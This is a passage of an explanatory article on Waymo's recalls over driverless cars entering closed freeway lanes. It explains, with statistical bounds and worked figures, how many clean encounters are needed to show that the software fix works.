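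Waymo also points out that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It described the November recalls to Engadget as "standard steps" in its approach to safety. Waymo can reasonably argue that a company acts responsibly when it reports faults and restricts its service. However, federal agencies are investigating a January 2026 incident in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

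A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still have a recurring fault. Waymo says it provides over half a million trips a week, which is about 2.9 million in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The 11 closed-lane incidents in that period were about one in every 260,000 trips. Even if several had ended in crashes, it would have been hard to tell from the average crash rate whether the cars handle closed lanes properly.

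The average is still the right measure for comparing the total harm from Waymo's cars with that from human drivers, but it is a poor measure of a repair to one fault. The useful figure for checking the repair is the share of freeway closures that the cars handle correctly. Calculating that share requires a count of the closures they met without incident.

The lack of injuries is also limited evidence of safety. Waymo's cars could still detect and avoid people while passing school buses, which may have prevented crashes. But a worker behind cones relies on traffic staying out of the lane. If one wrong entry in 100 led to a serious collision, there would still be about a 90% chance of seeing none in 11 entries.

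### About 3,000 clean encounters

Suppose a car wrongly enters a closed lane with probability p each time it meets a closure. If the encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean encounters, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000. Failures during the test raise the number:

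| Failures observed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | About 6,300 |

The company has to choose the number of encounters in advance, because the bounds no longer hold if it stops when the results look good.

A few quiet months can therefore be misleading. Suppose a fleet meets 500 closures over a summer, and its cars have a 1 in 500 chance of failing at each one. The fleet still has a 37% chance of getting through the summer without a failure. The repair would then look successful, and incidents in the autumn would seem like a sudden return of the problem even though the cars had not changed.

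A target of 1 in 1,000 may not be strict enough, either. At that rate, a fleet that encountered 200 closures a week would enter a closed lane about once every five weeks. The acceptable rate depends on how often the situation occurs and how much harm a failure could do. For school buses, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass them illegally, but that comparison doesn't by itself set an acceptable rate.

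Repeated visits to the same place are not independent. If 30 cars pass the same row of cones on one night, they see nearly the same scene and will tend to succeed or fail together. A common correction from survey statistics is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of cars that pass each closure and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 3,000 encounters spread over 100 closures, m is 30. If ρ is 0.5, the data are worth only about 194 independent encounters, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. The same problem affects failures. Engadget reports that the three cars near Burlingame entered construction zones on separate occasions, while CBS News describes a single incident. Three separate entries would be stronger evidence of a widespread fault than three cars misled by the same cones.

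Engineers should first check that the old software fails again in a reconstruction of each recorded incident. If it doesn't, the reconstruction is missing whatever caused the failure, and a pass with the new software means little. They should then run both versions on many other closures. It takes far fewer closures to show that the new version is better than to show that it rarely fails. If the old software fails in 10 of 100 closures and the new software in none, the repair has clearly helped, but the new failure rate could still be about 3%.

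Some test closures should differ from those the engineers used to develop the repair. For example, engineers could develop it using closures marked by cones and ramp signs, then test it on lanes blocked by patrol cars and construction vehicles. The tests should also count needless stops and slowdowns on open roads, because software that treats every stray cone as a closure would avoid construction zones but could cause rear-end collisions on a freeway.

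Software updates limit how long any result remains valid. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared after a change to a prediction feature that had not caused it before. Evidence from 3,000 encounters applies to the software version the cars were running at the time. After a significant update, engineers should at least rerun the simulated tests and monitor the first real encounters closely.

California's ban covers driverless tests as well as passenger service, which makes real encounters on freeways harder to collect. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel. A specialist who sees the car heading for cones will brake or steer away, so nobody will know whether the car would have stopped by itself. Counting every such intervention as a failure gives a cautious estimate. Engineers can also simulate what the car would have done without the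 intervention, if the simulator reproduces the closure and the car's response to it accurately enough.
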